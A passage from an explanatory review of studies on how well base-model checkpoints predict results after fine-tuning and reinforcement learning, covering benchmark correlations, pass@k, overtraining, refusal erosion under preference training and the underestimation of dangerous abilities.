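The average correlation was about 0.6 for the larger models and 0.5 for the smaller ones. It averaged above 0.5 at both sizes for science questions and tests of everyday knowledge, such as ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. The correlation was below 0.3 for WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it was −0.34 in the smaller models.

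Fan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reorganizes how models handle tasks that depend on fine points of language. Chance could also explain much of the pattern. With only nine mixtures, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95% range from about −0.1 to 0.9, and one of −0.34 has a range from about −0.8 to 0.4. The averages over groups of benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the result for any single benchmark. Models this small may also do little better than guessing on MNLI, which would make their scores mostly noise and useless for prediction.

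The results also depended on model size. Replacing ordinary web text with text filtered for educational content raised accuracy on sentence-inference tasks like MNLI by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. This reversal persisted after fine-tuning, though it was weaker. Confidence, the average probability a model gives to its chosen answer, correlated more strongly before and after fine-tuning in the smaller models (about 0.7) than in the larger ones (about 0.4).

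Fan and colleagues compared models on the same task, while Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych compared tasks in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models from base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The instruction-tuned models tended to solve, without examples, the same tasks that their base models could solve with examples in the prompt. Without examples, the base version of Llama 2 13B scored close to chance, so testing it that way would have missed this relationship.

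Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data limits what an instruction-tuned model can do, as it does for the base model, although the tasks in the instruction data also have some influence. A correlation across tasks is weak evidence for such a limit, because some tasks are harder than others for every model. A base model's scores would therefore probably also correlate with those of an instruction-tuned model from a different family. Comparing the two correlations would show how much of the result comes from shared pretraining.

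### Gains that appear only after fine-tuning

A base model's score can also stay flat while further pretraining improves the model that fine-tuning would produce. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 1B and compared each with its original version, which was given four solved examples in the prompt. The original checkpoints' MNLI scores did not improve at any point in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 6,000 MNLI examples greatly improved every checkpoint, and later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones after fine-tuning. The extra pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful for the task that the original scores didn't reflect.

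On HellaSwag, the original checkpoints improved early and then leveled off, and fine-tuning added nothing. Sun and Dredze conclude that fine-tuning helps most on tasks that a model hasn't visibly learned in pretraining. But part of the contrast between the two tasks may come from the kind of fine-tuning, because the models tested on MNLI were fine-tuned on MNLI itself, while the models tested on HellaSwag were fine-tuned on general instructions.

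The MNLI result could be another case of a model that can't yet use the answer format, since Sun and Dredze scored such tasks by the probability of each label's first token. This explanation would fit Erkan and colleagues' finding that a little format training brings the ranking of base models closer to their ranking after post-training.

### Loss as a forecast for reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss can predict later results better than early scores do, at least when the data stays the same. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games written as sequences of tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In reinforcement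 learning, a model got a reward only if it found every move in a puzzle's solution.

From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted this formula:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the expected score at C₀, and g is the gain from ten times as much reinforcement learning. For example, if f is 40% and g is 8 points, a model trained with a tenth of C₀ should score 32%. The gain g was larger for models pretrained on more tokens (a correlation of 0.84).

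The rank correlation between lower loss and a higher score was 0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a large amount. The correlation was weaker for scores right after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who picked a checkpoint by its score at that stage could therefore end up with a lower score after reinforcement learning than one who picked by loss.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, taken after 10 to 200 billion training tokens. All the checkpoints came from one main run in which the loss kept falling, so counting the tokens would have ranked them about as well. Neither experiment tests whether loss can be used to choose between two data mixes, where it fails to predict ordinary benchmark scores.

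### Does post-training create abilities or bring them out?

If post-training only brings out abilities that a base model already has, a good enough test of the base model could find them all. This is often called the elicitation view. Much of the evidence for it comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p,

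pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented test with two problems shows how reinforcement learning can raise one measure and lower the other:

| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 77% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model now gives a correct answer more than three times as often, but it can no longer solve the second problem. According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when k is large. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change during training. After four passes through the reinforcement learning data, pass@16 fell, but on the problems the model could still solve, the share of correct attempts kept rising.

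The chess study tracked the probability of each move and found more mixed results. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it more often moved correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often made wrong moves more likely. Shen and colleagues take the correct moves that rose into the top three as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than favor moves that were already likely.

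Whether this contradicts the elicitation view depends on what counts as already having an ability. A model that gives a move a 4% probability will play it at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time. Chess positions often have 30 or more legal moves, so 4% can be above the average for a legal move. Moves that started at one in a million would be much better evidence of a new ability than moves that started just below the 5% threshold. Yuan and colleagues (2025) dispute the view for a different reason, arguing that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pretraining into new ones, which Shen and colleagues also describe. A model might have each part of a solution but almost never put them together without further training.

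A model's scores after post-training can depend heavily on its earlier training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models on the same 100,000 mathematics examples. A model pretrained only on general web text then solved 6.0% of a corrected version of GSM8K, while one that had continued pretraining on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, solved 21.0%. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), a model pretrained without special reasoning data averaged 42.8% on mathematics after fine-tuning, while the best model pretrained with such data averaged 64.7%.

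These gaps fit the elicitation view, because fine-tuning couldn't make up for what pretraining had left out. But the better models had also seen more relevant text, so the gaps don't show that fine-tuning taught nothing. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* gives a mathematical account in which diverse and balanced pretraining data builds hidden abilities that post-training can later activate.

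### Unfinished checkpoints

A checkpoint from the middle of a run can look worse than a finished model that has seen the same amount of text. Qi and colleagues trained models to completion on 20 and 40 billion tokens, then compared them with checkpoints saved at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. After the same fine-tuning, all four tried the easiest problems in MATH:

| Model | Average on six multiple-choice benchmarks before fine-tuning (%) | MATH, one attempt (%) | MATH, at least one of 16 attempts (%) |
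|---|---|---|---|
| Finished run, 20 billion tokens | 46.4 | 2.8 | 17.9 |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion tokens | 46.1 | 2.5 | 11.4 |
| Finished run, 40 billion tokens | 49.4 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion tokens | 49.1 | 1.4 | 9.4 |

The multiple-choice scores differ by only 0.3 points, but at 40 billion tokens the finished model solves almost twice as many problems when given 16 attempts at each. This level of MATH has 437 test problems, so the gap of 8.6 points has a standard error of about 2.3 and is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. The single-attempt scores are much weaker evidence because they amount to 13 problems solved against 6. Each kind of run was done only once, so differences between runs may also explain some of the gap.

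Qi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the learning rate, which was still high when they saved the checkpoints. This matters when a developer compares a checkpoint of the current run with a finished model from an earlier project. The developer can first train a copy of the checkpoint a little longer with a falling learning rate. Shen and colleagues did this in their mathematics experiment, using 5 billion extra tokens for each checkpoint.

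### Can a model have too much pretraining?

Pretraining on more text doesn't guarantee a better model after post-training. In *EvoLM*, Qi and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, then trained them further on mathematics and fine-tuned them. They scored each model by its most common answer in 16 attempts. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 8% to 15% between 20 and 80 billion tokens, but only to 17% at 320 billion. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, several measures fell after 160 billion tokens.

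Springer and colleagues (2025) call the stronger form of this problem "catastrophic overtraining". According to Qi and colleagues' summary of that work, pretraining beyond a certain point makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Fine-tuning then destroys more of what the model had already learned, so a model with a better pretraining score can become a worse assistant.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) supports only part of that account. It reports that fine-tuned versions of late checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with the fine-tuned final checkpoint, so the last part of pretraining brought little visible benefit or harm. But with longer pretraining, the choice of fine-tuning data had a larger effect on the model's behavior. The loss also kept falling on conversations like those used for fine-tuning,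 while it stopped improving or got slightly worse on a different set of conversations.

A developer would therefore like to measure how well a checkpoint will adapt, and not only what it can do now. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose a quantity called downstream free energy for this purpose. In Bayesian statistics, the free energy of a region of possible weights has this general form:

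free energy = −ln (average of e^(−n × loss) over the region)

Here n is the number of examples of the new task, and the loss measures how badly each setting of the weights does on them. The free energy is low if many settings near the checkpoint do well. A checkpoint surrounded by many good settings can have a lower free energy than one with a single excellent setting nearby, and fine-tuning is more likely to reach one of the many good settings than the single excellent one.

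Computing this directly would require data from the new task, which developers may not have during pretraining. Munn and Wei report that their criterion needs no such data and reliably correlates with better results after fine-tuning. This makes it a promising addition to benchmark scores, though developers would still have to check it on models and tasks like their own.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) tested several Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, making 1,000 versions of each by randomly changing its weights. The changes improved larger models more often, but a version that did better on one task often did worse on others. Picking good versions and combining their answers worked well enough to serve as a form of post-training.

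However, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) matched or exceeded those gains on most reasoning tasks without changing any weights, by adding random numbers to the scores from which the model picks its next token. The gains may therefore come from producing varied answers, keeping the variants that do well on validation questions, and voting. This explanation is consistent with the elicitation view, since the original weights could already produce the right answers. The result also weakens the evidence that large models have special "expert" weights near the original ones, although it doesn't test Munn and Wei's criterion.

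### Equal scores can hide different responses to training

Two models can be equally good after fine-tuning and still respond differently to the next stage of training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started with a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies on another 500 million tokens, each from a different source, such as general web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers.

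All six copies then got the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Their scores for refusal, following instructions and general ability were within about one point of each other. Next came the same preference training, which was meant to make the models more helpful and weakened their refusals. The researchers measured the loss of refusals as

erosion = refusal rate before preference training − refusal rate after it

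The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy trained last on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained last on safety text, which hadn't started with a higher rate. The other four copies had little or no protection against the drop. The safety text also gave no protection when it came earlier and was followed by web text.

The 8.2-point gap is large compared with its standard deviation of 0.9 over three seeds. But those seeds varied the later stages, and Lu and colleagues seem to have trained each copy on its last 500 million tokens only once. Similar results in Pythia 1B, and after reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, make it less likely that the gap is due to chance. The effect nearly vanished when the last stage was only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. In the experiment with the 8.2-point gap, it was about 1%, close to midtraining's share in Olmo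 3, so it would be worth measuring the effect at Olmo 3's scale.

Other abilities can also differ in how well they survive further training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages and found that performance right after post-training didn't reliably predict how much of an ability the model would keep after further fine-tuning. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' two Olmo 3 checkpoints came from a single pretraining run but scored differently on GPQA after the same mathematics training.

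Sometimes the model with the highest score is not the best one after further training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned coding models for between one and about six passes through the data, then used reinforcement learning. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best pass@10 reached during reinforcement learning fell from 80.6% to 48.1% with longer fine-tuning. The versions that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to do worse after it.

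Their explanation starts from how the model learns. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model makes g attempts at a problem, and the training favors attempts that did better than the group's average. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected variance of the rewards within the group is

variance = p × (1 − p) × (g − 1) ÷ g

With eight attempts, the expected variance of the pass/fail scores is 0.22 when the model's chance of success, p, is 50%, and 0.009 when p is 1%. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the model learns nothing from that problem. Long fine-tuning can make a model give almost the same answer every time, which pushes p toward 0% or 100% on many problems and leaves the model less to learn from. A score from single attempts can't show how varied a model's attempts are, because it measures only how often the model is right.

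### Why a low score doesn't rule out a dangerous ability

Developers may also want to know early whether a model will be able to do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network without help. Underestimating an ability is then a more serious mistake than overestimating it, and developers who test a base model can easily underestimate abilities that depend on many steps.

The error can be large for coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix real bugs in software projects by reading files, running commands and editing code until the tests pass. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin et al., 2026) reports that base models score near zero even with many attempts, because they can't operate the tools reliably.

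Short coding tests don't require the tools, but some of them are poor predictors of the later agent's performance. Across ten base models and their post-trained versions, the rank correlation between the base model's score and the post-trained model's SWE-bench Verified score was 0.09 for MBPP and −0.39 for HumanEval. With only ten pairs, −0.39 could easily be chance, so it doesn't mean that better HumanEval scores lead to worse agents. The correlation was much higher, at 0.83, for RepoBench, where the model completes code using other files from the same project.

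Yu and colleagues found a way to test the base models inside a real task. They took recordings of strong agents that had fixed a fault and ran the project's tests after every change to the code. The first change that made the tests pass is the decisive step. They gave each base model everything that happened before it and measured three things:

- how many bits per byte the model needed to predict the agent's successful action;
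- how often it picked that action from a list of four, where the other three had failed the tests;
- how often at least one of its own attempts to continue passed the tests.

For recordings from DeepSWE, a separate coding benchmark, the rank correlations with later SWE-bench Verified scores were 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95. The post-trained models came from different developers with different methods, so Yu and colleagues also gave three of the base models the same fine-tuning:

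| Base model | Passes the tests within 32 attempts at the decisive step (%) | SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 13.1 | 28.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 34.6 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 46.9 | 61.2 |

Three models are too few to estimate how strong the relationship is. Much of the work in the recording is also done before the decisive step. The agent may already have found the fault and written most of the repair, so a base model's success at that step doesn't show that it could have completed the whole task. But the last column shows how much 1,000 steps of fine-tuning can improve models of a kind that scores near zero without it. If the task had been an attack on a network, testing the base model on the whole task would have given almost no warning of what it could do after fine-tuning.

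A model that never succeeds in a small test may also have an ability that reinforcement learning could strengthen. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, it has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row and about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. If the same model makes attempts in groups of eight, about 8% of the groups will include at least one success that reinforcement learning can reward.

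A developer can make a low result more informative by helping the checkpoint as much as possible. They can provide solved examples, measure the probability of correct actions, let the model continue from partway through a task, and fine-tune a copy on harmless tasks that use the same tools. If the model still fails, it is less likely to have the dangerous ability, but the result applies only to that checkpoint with that help. The finished model needs to be tested separately after post-training, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that its refusals need testing again after any further training.
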